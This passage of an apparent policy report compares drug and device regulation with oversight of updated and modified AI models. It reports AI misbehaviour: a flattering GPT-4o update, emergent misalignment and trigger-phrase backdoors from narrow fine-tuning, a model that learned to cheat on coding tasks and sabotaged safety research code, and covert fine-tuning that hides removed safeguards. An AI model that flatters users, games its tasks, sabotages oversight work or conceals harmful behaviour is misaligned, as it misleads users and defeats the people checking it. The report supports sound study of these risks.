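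If an update misses its pass mark, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Selling the changed device anyway would generally be illegal, and FDA could seize it. A manufacturer usually has to apply again to change the plan itself. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), says the August 2025 version of the guidance includes a flowchart to help companies decide whether a change needs a new application.

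Few manufacturers used these plans at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent) had one. More than half of those 28 devices were for radiology.

One device updated under such a plan is Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions. The new version had to meet the same pass marks as the original, both for finding patients with the disease and for ruling it out in patients without it. The developer ran the final test on patients who were not in the training data, and checked that results for subgroups were no worse than with the previous version. The fixed pass marks prevent a gradual decline over many updates, and the subgroup check can reveal a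 loss that doesn't show in the overall figures.

This approach depends on choosing the right measure. Chakraborty (2026) criticizes FDA's guidance in *Beyond P-Values* for not specifying how to measure safety over time. In Chakraborty's simulation, a disease gradually becomes more or less common while hospitals use software to predict it. Over a year, the software still ranks patients by risk as well as before, but the typical error in its stated probabilities rises from 2 to 12 percentage points. A manufacturer that checked only the ranking would miss this. The example is artificial, but doctors often act on the probability, so the error could lead them to treat the wrong patients.

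Manufacturers can write such plans because their software has one task and doctors can usually establish the right answer for each patient. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every use in advance, and many requests have no single correct answer.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

The EU's rules for general-purpose models rely on comparison with an earlier model. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and it was published on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the safety rules for the most advanced models. Before release, a developer must assess "systemic risks", such as a model helping people make biological weapons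 or escaping human control. It must also look for qualified outsiders to test the model.

The code relaxes some of these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. A reference model must meet these criteria:

- It was on the market before the code came out, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
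- The developer making the comparison knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The code assumes that developers know enough about their own models to use them for comparison. To use a rival's model, a developer would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights. Companies rarely share that much, so developers will probably make most comparisons with their own earlier models.

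The new model then has to meet three conditions:

| What the developer compares | Condition |
|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm |
| Benchmark scores | Scores on relevant quick benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error |
| Other characteristics | No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk |

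A high score counts against the new model because these benchmarks measure capability, and a more capable model can usually do more damage. The code lets developers ignore minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. A company's most powerful new model will rarely qualify, so the test is mainly useful for smaller models and modest updates.

When developers compare scores and characteristics, they must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and gaps in their knowledge of the reference model. The code gives no figure for the margin and no method for setting it. If a reference model later loses its status, for instance because someone discovers a serious risk, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The newer model can apparently stay on sale in the meantime, unless the discovery shows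 that its own risks are unacceptable.

The main benefit of passing is that the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test the model for that risk before release. This saves time, since the code considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. The developer also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to test for that risk after release. It still has to assess the model itself and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. But the developer decides whether the models are similar, and if it is wrong, there may be no outside evaluator to notice.

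### Which changes require a new assessment

Measure 7.6 of the code requires developers to keep their safety reports up to date. A developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Examples include:

- further training, new tools or more computing power per answer that materially change what the model can do or tends to do
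- a material change in how people use the model or in the products that contain it
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- evidence that the earlier tests were misleading, or much better tests.

The developer must repeat the full risk assessment as part of the update, but it can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. If a deliberate change to the model prompted the update, the developer must finish the assessment and the report before releasing the change. Otherwise, it must finish them within a reasonable time after discovering the problem. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless a model has not changed, will soon have a more capable successor or passes the "similarly safe or safer" test.

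CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the rule as requiring the full process before a "significant update". A developer has to judge whether a change is significant before fully testing the changed model, as a manufacturer does under FDA's reporting categories for biologics. The code partly addresses this weakness by requiring quick, often automated evaluations at points the developer sets in advance, such as after a certain amount of further training. Those evaluations can show that a change judged small has had a large effect, if they measure the affected behaviour.

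### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI had run several kinds of test on the GPT-4o update that it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It praised poor ideas, encouraged users' anger and urged some of them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in May why it had approved the update. The update's results on the usual offline tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

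The trial with users was misleading because people often enjoy flattery, so the fault probably improved the result. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favoured agreeable answers for the same reason. OpenAI had combined this with several other changes that each looked beneficial alone, and suspected that together they had weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check. Changes to the settings of an antibody production tank can also look beneficial alone but do harm together.

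OpenAI at least had an exact copy of the previous version and restored it for everyone in about 24 hours. It later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics looked good.

The EU's code did not yet exist, and it might not have stopped the update even if it had. Measure 7.6 covers changes in a model's tendencies, but OpenAI would have had to recognise this change as material and connect flattery with a systemic risk. The nearest such risk is "harmful manipulation", which the code describes as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. A chatbot that flatters hundreds of millions of people could distort a lot of beliefs, but it is debatable whether that is strategic. The benchmark comparison would not have helped either, since a model can become more flattering without becoming more capable.

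### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour with no obvious connection to the training examples. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model about other subjects.

On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20 per cent of the answers were "misaligned". For example, some recommended that AI should enslave people, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

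The flawed code alone does not explain the misalignment, because the same kind of training did not misalign the model when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In another version of the training examples, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present, but less than 0.1 per cent of the time without it. A developer who compared this model with the original on ordinary prompts would have found almost no difference.

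In June 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports instead of code. Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and even a model with half a billion weights was affected. Betley and colleagues' work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported misalignment rates of up to 50 per cent.

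These researchers chose harmful examples on purpose, which a careful developer would not do. A study Anthropic published in November 2025 was closer to ordinary practice. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from the company's own training programme where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and in 12 per cent of tests it also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project, although nobody had trained it to do that. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent.

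The EU's benchmark condition would probably not detect any of these models. Their training does not aim to teach a dangerous capability, so there is little reason to expect higher scores. The code's condition on other characteristics covers tendencies, but only known differences count, and a developer learns of a difference by testing for it. Given these findings, a developer that fine-tunes a model should test a wide range of behaviour unrelated to the fine-tuning, including how the model acts as an agent.

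Examining the model's internal activity may also help. OpenAI researchers reported in June 2025 that one pattern, which they linked to morally dubious characters in the training text, became more active in misaligned models. They also found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect. A developer could measure this pattern before and after each update, but a different kind of misalignment might not involve it.

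### Ten small losses

A series of updates can do damage even when every comparison is accurate. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of test prompts safely, and its developer accepts any update that scores within two percentage points of the version before it. Each of the next ten updates loses one point:

| Version | Safe answers | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the original |
|---|---|---|---|
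| Original | 95% | None | None |
| Update 1 | 94% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Update 2 | 93% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Update 3 | 92% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Update 10 | 85% | 1 point | 10 points |

All ten updates pass, but the share of unsafe answers has risen from 5 to 15 per cent. If the developer had compared each update with the original, the third would have failed.

Statistical tests between neighbouring versions would not reveal the trend. If the developer uses 1,000 new prompts for each version, the standard error of the first difference is:

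√(0.95 × 0.05/1,000 + 0.94 × 0.06/1,000) ≈ 0.010, or 1 point

Chance alone would therefore often produce a difference at least as large as a real loss of one point. The loss over all ten updates is more than seven standard errors, so a comparison with the original would clearly show it.

Whether the EU's code prevents this depends on which version a developer can use as the reference. The glossary in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code, defines "model" in these comparisons as a single version. A developer must therefore choose one version of GPT-4o, for example, rather than the whole series.

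A version released after the code came out can be a reference only if it has been through the full risk assessment. The code describes models that pass by comparison as having "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment. On a strict reading, such a model cannot become the next reference, so every update must be compared with a fully assessed version. That would stop the drift in the example. But the code doesn't state this directly, and a developer could argue that a model has been through the full assessment if the developer did everything the rules required for it. The AI Office could settle this with one sentence of guidance.

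American law is clearer about medical devices. Manufacturers bring many new devices to market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version FDA cleared, without any later changes made under the plan. A changed version can serve as the comparator only after FDA has cleared it in a later application.

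Even the strict reading of the EU's code leaves two gaps. Models on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as references without any formal assessment, unless there is good reason to think their risks are unacceptable. A developer can also put a slightly worse version through a full assessment, including outside tests, and use it as the new reference. The remaining protection is the limit on acceptable risk in the developer's own safety framework, which the developer can revise. Developers therefore need to look for drift across several changes, as Q5E recommends for biologics. Fibresolve's combination of fixed pass marks and a check against the previous version would be a good example to follow.

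### Which changes a comparison can cover

A comparison is most useful when the change is small, the old and new versions do the same work, and testers can run both on the same prompts. Common changes to AI models differ a lot in these respects:

| Change | Could a comparison replace a full assessment? |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | Usually |
| New system prompt | Often, with broad tests and a gradual release |
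| Fine-tuning | Only for limited changes, and with tests of unrelated behaviour |
| Added tools | Only for tasks the model could already do |
| New base model | No, unless it is clearly less capable than the reference |

Quantisation stores each of a model's weights with fewer digits, so that the model needs less memory. Developers intend the smaller version to behave like the original, and they can check this prompt by prompt. Suppose the original fails 200 of 20,000 safety prompts and the quantised version fails 206. That small difference could result from 40 new failures and 34 old ones that have disappeared. If 30 of the new failures involve questions about medicines, the developer has a problem that comparing the totals would not reveal.

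In one important exception from 2024, Egashira and colleagues built models that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code or inserted unwanted content once a user quantised them. Developers therefore have to test the version people will run.

A system prompt is the standing instruction that a model receives before a user's first message. Changing it doesn't alter the model's weights and takes seconds to reverse, but it can affect every conversation. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI blamed a software change, live for 16 hours, that had added old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Comparing how the old and new versions replied to provocative posts might well have revealed the problem before release.

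Fine-tuning is harder to judge because the number of examples is a poor guide to the size of the effect, as Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples show. If a company only wants its model to format invoices a particular way, comparing the model before and after the change could be enough, as long as the comparison also covers unrelated conversations and work as an agent. Training that rewards a model for completing long tasks deserves a new assessment, because it can change how the model pursues a goal.

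When a developer adds a tool, such as one for sending emails, there may be no record of the old version doing the same thing safely. Comparing the two versions can show that the model's conversations haven't deteriorated, but the developer has to test the new actions separately. A new base model needs a full assessment because it differs from its predecessor in almost everything, including abilities that nobody has yet thought to test.

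### From test scores to harm

A comparison can show that two versions have similar scores, but someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. For influenza vaccines, FDA can base that decision on the link between antibody levels and protection. AI developers need similar evidence linking changes in test scores to changes in harm among users.

OpenAI published some relevant figures in October 2025, after updating GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. It reported how often the old and new versions gave unsatisfactory answers in deliberately difficult test conversations. It also estimated how much such answers had declined in real use:

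| Subject | Unsatisfactory answers in tests | Decline in tests | Estimated decline in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% |

All three areas improved, as the tests had predicted, but two improved by less than predicted. This is encouraging, but three results from one company are not enough to calibrate a test. The figures are also for bad answers, not injuries. To measure the effect on people, a developer could randomly assign consenting users to the current or new version, then ask both groups about their health and decisions some weeks later. OpenAI compared two groups of users before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it measured whether they liked the model.

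With such evidence, a regulator could base the safety margin on harm. Suppose each extra percentage point of failures on a test leads to 200 more harmful conversations per million, and the regulator will tolerate no more than 100 extra. The margin should then be half a percentage point. If the current model fails 5 per cent of the prompts, a developer would need to test each version on about 23,500 prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that an equally safe update is within that margin. With a margin of two points, about 1,500 prompts would be enough, but an approved update could cause up to 400 more harmful conversations per million.

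The developer would have to recheck the link after any substantial change to its training methods, just as laboratories needed new assays for purified whooping cough vaccines. The link could also break if the model was trained on material like the test or could identify the test.

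## Approving natural mixtures and copies by another maker

A developer that updates its own AI model has the old version and its training records, but another company that wants to copy or adapt the model may have little more than the model's answers. Drug companies face the same problem when they copy a rival's medicine. Copying is hardest when nobody can fully describe the original, and plant extracts are an extreme case.

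### How FDA approves a plant extract

FDA uses the term "botanical drug" for medicines made from plants, algae or large fungi, but not for highly purified substances such as the cancer drug paclitaxel. In *Botanical Drug Development* (2016), FDA applies its usual standards of safety and benefit to these drugs but accepts that a company may not know which ingredients are active. It generally treats the whole extract of a single plant as the active ingredient, so the company does not have to show what each compound contributes.

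The hard part is showing that later batches will work like those in the trials. A company starts by confirming the plant's species through appearance, microscopy and chemistry, and may add a DNA test if the plant could be confused with close relatives. It also records where the plant grows and how workers harvest, store and process it.

Chemists then record a profile of the extract, often with chromatography, which separates the compounds and shows them as peaks. They do not have to identify every peak, but the profile must be sensitive to changes in the raw material or the process. FDA also wants the measured groups of compounds to account for the weight of the sample. If 100 milligrams of extract contains 80 milligrams of known compounds, sugars, fats and ash, the chemists still have 20 milligrams to account for.

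When chemical tests leave too much doubt, the company adds a potency assay, preferably one that measures the effect through which the drug is thought to work. It can also use its clinical trial to test whether differences between batches matter. FDA recommends randomly assigning patients at each hospital to different batches, and choosing batches that vary as much as the commercial ones will. If each hospital received only one batch, nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the batch or the hospital.

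Another approach is to test several doses. If they all beat the placebo by about the same amount, moderate variation in strength probably does not matter. The trial needs a placebo group because an ineffective drug would also give the same result at every dose.

FDA considers all this evidence together. A company that can describe its extract well may need less evidence from the assay or from its control of the plant. If the company later moves to a new growing area or changes how it harvests, FDA decides case by case how much new evidence to require.

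### Veregen and crofelemer

The first prescription drug approved this way was Veregen, a green tea extract ointment for genital warts, in 2006. Masters (2009), in *Sinecatechins (Veregen) for External Genital and Perianal Warts*, noted that its mechanism was not yet known. Veregen's label, reproduced by DrugCentral, gives the combined results of two randomised trials in which patients applied the ointment for up to 16 weeks. All warts cleared in 53.6 per cent of the 397 patients on Veregen and 35.3 per cent of the 207 who used the same ointment without the extract.

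One of those trials, *Sinecatechins, a defined green tea extract* (2008), compared two strengths of ointment in 502 patients. Warts cleared completely in 57.2% of patients on the 15% ointment, 56.3% of those on the 10% ointment, and 33.7% of those without the extract. So a batch somewhat weaker than intended would probably still have worked.

Crofelemer, now sold as Mytesi, was harder to approve. It comes from the red latex of a South American tree, harvested in the wild. People there have long used the latex, called "dragon's blood", to treat diarrhoea. Napo Pharmaceuticals' *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2020) describes the drug as a mixture of chains built mainly from four kinds of unit in random order, averaging 5 to 7.5 units in length. A chain of six units could have 4^6, or 4,096, different sequences.

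The main trial involved 374 people with HIV who had long-lasting diarrhoea. Patients counted as responders if they had no more than two watery bowel movements a week in at least two of the four weeks. On the approved dose, 18 per cent responded, compared with 8 per cent on placebo, so about ten people would have to take the drug for one extra person to respond. The benefit was modest, but no other drug had been approved for this condition.

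FDA's *Summary Review* describes how agency staff disagreed about the chemistry. The chemistry reviewer opposed approval because there was no reliable test of the drug's identity. Without one, FDA could not confirm that commercial batches matched those in the trials, or detect adulteration. This concern was serious because the heparin contamination had happened only four years earlier. The botanical reviewer replied that specifications for plant drugs can rarely be as exact as those for pure chemicals, and considered the overall controls adequate.

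Pink Sheet's *A Question Of Identity* reports that Janet Woodcock, the head of FDA's drug centre, had to settle the dispute. The two teams agreed on a potency assay, and FDA approved crofelemer in 2012.

Another argument for approval was that small differences between batches would not matter. Crofelemer blocks channels that carry chloride, and with it water, into the gut. FDA cited an estimated concentration in the gut of 178 micromoles per litre. In one type of cell, 7 was enough to halve the flow of chloride, and in another it took 50. In the simplest model of such a drug:

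share of the flow blocked = concentration ÷ (concentration + concentration that halves the flow)

In the first type of cell, the drug blocks 96 per cent of the flow, and a batch one-fifth weaker would still block 95 per cent. In the second type, the weaker batch would block 74 per cent instead of 78. Reviewers described the effect as fully saturated, which fits the first result better than the second.

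The trials do not settle the question either. An earlier study found no clear relationship between dose and response, but its results compared with placebo were also inconsistent. Comparing batches within the main trial would not have helped much. If the 136 patients on the approved dose had been split equally among three batches, the difference between any two batches would have had a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, which is more than the drug's benefit over placebo. The potency assay was therefore important because it could detect a weak batch that a trial of this size would miss.

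Few companies have completed this process. According to *Scientific and Regulatory Approach to Botanical Drug Development* (2020), FDA had received more than 800 botanical trial applications and requests for early meetings before 2018 but had approved only Veregen and crofelemer. Some products probably account for several of those submissions, and many drugs of every kind fail in trials, so the low number of approvals does not mean FDA rejected the rest. FDA's *What is a Botanical Drug?* now lists four approved prescription products. The two newer ones are a birch bark gel for wounds and a pineapple enzyme mixture for burns.

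### Premarin and enoxaparin

Woodcock had faced a related question in 1997, when companies wanted to sell synthetic copies of Premarin. Premarin, which American women had used since 1942 to treat symptoms of menopause, is a mixture of oestrogens from the urine of pregnant mares. FDA had treated two of the oestrogens as the active ingredients, but there was evidence that a minor one might also contribute to the effect. The agency refused to approve synthetic copies until somebody had worked out which ingredients contributed.

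FDA was more open to a copy made from mares' urine. It said it could approve one before anyone had identified all the active ingredients, as long as the detailed chemical composition was known. A copy made from the same source is more likely to contain an important ingredient that nobody has recognised. In 1999, FDA approved Cenestin, a synthetic mixture of nine oestrogens, but as a new drug with its own trial evidence.

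The refusal also protected Premarin's manufacturer from competition, although the manufacturer had never had to identify the active ingredients itself. But studies of Premarin itself supported its safety and benefits, while the copiers wanted to rely on those studies for a mixture that might lack something important.

In July 2010, FDA approved a generic version of enoxaparin, another complex natural mixture, without a trial of whether it prevented blood clots. Manufacturers make enoxaparin by cutting the long sugar chains of pig heparin into shorter ones. The generic came from Sandoz, which had to match the original on five kinds of evidence:

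| Evidence | What Sandoz had to match |
|---|---|
| Physical and chemical properties | Features such as the range of chain weights |
| Source and cutting method | Heparin from pig intestines, cut by an equivalent chemical reaction |
| Structure of the chains | The building blocks, the fragments the chains break into, and the order of units |
| Activity in the laboratory | The effect on clotting and on particular clotting factors |
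| Effect in people | Changes in volunteers' blood after a dose |

FDA also checked whether impurities in the generic might provoke an immune reaction. Sanofi, which made the original, argued that nobody could show two such mixtures were the same without describing them completely. It sued FDA, but a federal court upheld the approval in 2012.

No single test on the list would have been enough. The heparin adulterant, for example, had shown that a different substance can also slow clotting. But to pass them all, a substance that differed from enoxaparin in an important way would have had to match it in source, structure, laboratory activity and effect on the blood. Sandoz did not need Sanofi's production records, because the cutting reaction leaves recognisable structures at the ends of the chains. The proposed copies of Premarin, by contrast, had a different source and lacked some of the original's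 ingredients, and nobody knew whether those ingredients mattered.

### Biosimilars and the trials FDA wants to drop

Copies of antibodies and other large proteins follow a separate route that Congress created in 2010. Such a copy, called a biosimilar, must be highly similar to the original, apart from minor differences in inactive components, with no clinically meaningful difference in safety, purity or potency.

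The developer first compares the structure of the two proteins and what they do in laboratory tests, and adds animal studies if necessary. It then gives both products to people and measures how much reaches the blood, how long it stays there and whether the immune system reacts. If doubt remains, it runs a comparative efficacy trial, which tests whether the two products treat a disease equally well. For years, most developers ran such a trial because FDA usually expected one.

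In October 2025, FDA proposed in draft guidance to drop this trial for many products. The agency said that such trials take one to three years, cost $24 million on average and are less sensitive than laboratory tests. A developer could generally skip the trial under these conditions:

- Both products come from cell lines grown from a single cell, are highly purified and can be well characterised.
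- Scientists understand how the product's measurable properties relate to its benefit, and can test those properties.
- A study of drug levels in people is feasible and relevant.

The third condition excludes some drugs that act locally, such as those injected into the eye, because their level in the blood is a poor measure of their effect.

The argument about sensitivity is convincing for drugs given at a dose where the response has levelled off. At such a dose, as with crofelemer, a copy could be noticeably weaker and still help nearly as many patients. Laboratory tests also revealed the drift in Herceptin that may explain the result of Samsung Bioepis's trial.

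Laboratory tests are less dependable for immune reactions, and might have missed the problem with HX575's syringes. Under FDA's proposal, immune reactions would still need to be assessed in people, but a small study could miss a rare reaction, so the agency would still depend on monitoring after approval.

### Why a copier has more to prove

A company that changes its own process usually knows exactly what it changed. It can test samples from every stage of production, before and after the change, and it has years of data linking its process to results in patients. A company copying the product starts with a different cell line and process, and has to infer the important features of the original from vials it buys. It needs years of purchases just to measure the normal variation between batches.

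FDA has the original maker's confidential file but cannot share it with the copier. Because the copier cannot know the details of the original process, it must provide extra evidence about the finished product.

This arrangement can seem unfair, because Herceptin stayed on sale while it drifted, whereas a copier might have struggled to win approval with a difference that large. The disparity is a better reason to watch original makers more closely than to ask less of copiers.

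Companies that build on another developer's AI model also differ in what they can see:

| Company | What it can examine | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Drug maker changing its own process | Both processes, samples from each stage and old batches | Little |
| Biosimilar developer | Finished vials of the original | The original cell line and production records |
| Developer fine-tuning an open-weight model | The exact weights | Much of the training data and many of the safety tests |
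| Developer training on another model's answers | Answers to the prompts it sends | The weights, the training data and any separate safety filters |

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. A developer that fine-tunes one has an advantage over a biosimilar company because it can start from a perfect copy. In distillation, a developer sends another developer's model many prompts and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer may copy much of the original's ability this way without learning how the original developer made the model safe.

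### When a modifier becomes responsible in the EU

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that developed the model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third as many computing operations as training the original did. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for the most advanced models and a third of 10^23 for others.

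A company that crosses this line has to document its changes, including any new training data. If the original is one of the most advanced models, the company must also assess and reduce serious risks.

Hardly any attempt to remove a model's safeguards would come close to the line. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The limit for a modifier is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens would take:

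6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

This is one 500,000th of the limit, yet much smaller fine-tuning runs have caused emergent misalignment. The rule spares thousands of small companies from paperwork, but it measures the effort behind a change rather than how dangerous the change is.

A developer that trains a new model by distillation is that model's provider from the start, if the model is general-purpose. But the guidelines do not require the developer to show that the new model has kept the original model's safeguards. Distillation can also produce a capable model with relatively little computation, so the new model may fall below the 10^25 threshold and avoid the strictest rules unless the Commission designates it.

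### Regulating the modifier or the original developer

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares several ways to deal with modified models. It calls anyone who modifies another company's model a "downstream developer" and the company that built the model the "upstream developer".

One option is to regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring them to register or test their models. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without relying on the original developer. But Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Small companies might struggle to afford to comply, and some would not know enough about the original model to test their changes properly.

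Governments could instead make upstream developers responsible for foreseeable modifications. A developer might have to test what happens when someone fine-tunes its model, check who its customers are and cut off those who remove safeguards. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, and many developers already do some of these things. But developers cannot predict every modification, and they cannot cut off someone who has already downloaded the weights. Strict duties could also encourage them to forbid useful changes.

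The lightest option is to issue voluntary guidance or clarify when people can sue for damages. Courts can deal with harms nobody anticipated, but only after they happen, and victims may struggle to prove which modification caused the harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, though they note that the link is hard to prove.

They recommend starting with voluntary guidance, and placing duties on upstream developers when governments regulate those companies. Downstream developers would have duties only if evidence of harm justified them. Even then, the duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the downstream developer had either knowingly and significantly weakened its safeguards or had other reasons to expect unacceptable risk. These developers would have to register and show either that their changes did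 not raise the risk too far or that they had dealt with the risk.

This test is better targeted than the EU's because it would cover a small fine-tuning run that removes safeguards. But it relies on developers to be honest about what they know, and it could miss those who weaken safeguards by accident. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened safeguards.

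They also compare modified models with generic drugs, and suggest that a downstream developer could show that its model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original. This would be a useful minimum, but the suggestion makes the task sound easier than it is. Benchmarks are most like the laboratory activity tests for enoxaparin, which were only one of five kinds of evidence.

### Why matching answers are weak evidence

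A derived model can agree with the original on nearly every prompt and still be much less safe. Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts, 100 of them dangerous, and the original refuses all 100. If the derived model answers 30 of the dangerous prompts and otherwise behaves identically, the two models still agree on 99.7 per cent of the test.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, created several models in 2025 by fine-tuning other companies' open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. The new models were better at mathematics and other reasoning tasks. But when Zhou and colleagues tested a model made this way, they found it less safe than the safety-trained model it was based on, a difference that reasoning scores alone would not have shown.

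Testing more refusals helps, but two models can refuse the same request for different reasons. Research that Qi and colleagues presented in 2025 found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When they made a model without safety training begin its answer with a refusal, it usually went on to refuse. Further training can easily change those first tokens, and therefore the rest of the answer.

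In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues built a deeper safeguard by removing text about biological threats from the training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models with conventional safeguards could withstand. The models were small, and they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. A copy distilled from one of these models could refuse the same requests but lose those refusals after very little fine-tuning.

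Someone who modifies a model can also hide that its safeguards are gone. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, despite checks on the training data and on the model's inputs and outputs. In 2025, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to give detailed answers to harmful requests, and showed that a backdoor could hide this behaviour.

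A distilled model may also fail to refuse requests that the original refuses. The original's refusals may come from a separate filter, which the new model does not inherit, or the developer may discard refusals from the training data because they are useless for teaching mathematics or programming. If the two models share the same starting weights, the new model may also pick up the original's traits from seemingly unrelated data, which is called subliminal learning.

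A better comparison would measure how much effort it takes to break each model's safeguards. FDA already expects makers of botanical drugs to stress-test their products to see how they degrade. Similarly, testers could attack the original and derived models for the same number of hours and, if the weights are available, fine-tune both on the same harmful data. If the original's safeguards last through thousands of training steps and the derived model's fail after ten, the developer has not preserved them, even if the two models gave identical answers before fine-tuning.

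## Watching a product after approval and withdrawing it

Two rotavirus vaccines carry a risk so small that it did not show up in trials of more than 60,000 infants, and researchers found it only after approval. To find such harms, regulators collect reports from anyone who suspects a product has made someone ill, and they search the records that hospitals and insurers already keep.

### Reports raise suspicions and records test them

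In the United States, doctors, manufacturers and patients can report illness after vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which CDC and FDA set up in 1990. The European Medicines Agency runs EudraVigilance, a similar system for all medicines. Neither system requires people to show that the product caused the illness. CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion piece by the physician Jake Scott, points out that most events in VAERS have nothing to do with vaccination and that the number of reports rises and falls with media attention. People also don't report vaccinations that go well, so VAERS has no reliable count of how many were given, and the same number of reports could come from a dangerous vaccine or a widely used one.

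Most reports are about minor problems. Johnson & Johnson's single-dose COVID-19 vaccine, which FDA authorised in February 2021, drew 13,725 reports in about seven weeks. In *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021), Shay, Gee and colleagues classed 97 per cent of them as not serious. The rest included 88 deaths. Three of the people who died had a rare clotting condition, and preliminary reviews linked none of the other deaths to the vaccine.

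In March 2026 FDA launched a platform that shows reports in real time and, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* (2026), replaces VAERS and several other databases. It was unclear how anyone would check the reports before they appeared. In October the health department proposed paying doctors to report suspected vaccine injuries to VAERS. Scott objects that this would raise the number of recorded injuries whether or not real injuries increased. More complete reporting would be useful, but a sudden change in who reports makes it harder to compare years.

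Linked health records show how many people received a product, which researchers need to know to calculate how often recipients fall ill. The Vaccine Safety Datalink combines vaccination and medical records from nine American health organisations, with data on more than 12 million people a year, so researchers can compare how often vaccinated and unvaccinated people fall ill. FDA's Sentinel system covers many more people. Participating insurers and hospitals keep their own data, run FDA's search program on it and send back mainly totals, so most patient records never leave the organisation that holds them.

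### How many cases to expect by chance

When researchers have no unvaccinated group to hand, they can compare the number of cases with the number that would have occurred anyway:

expected cases = people exposed × background rate × risk period

The background rate is how often the illness occurs without the product. CDC used this calculation in April 2021, when VAERS had received reports of six people who developed a clot in the veins that drain the brain after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. They also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form, which is unusual in someone with a clot. All six were women aged 18 to 48, and one had died. By then, Americans had received 6.86 million doses of the vaccine.

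Shimabukuro (2021), in *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*, set out CDC's figures. Women aged 20 to 50 had received 1,402,712 of the doses. Vaccination had been under way for 41 days, so the average recipient had had about half that time in which to fall ill. If one person in 100,000 normally has such a clot each year, the expected number is:

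1,402,712 × 1/100,000 × 20.5/365 ≈ 0.79

Published background rates varied, so CDC tried several:

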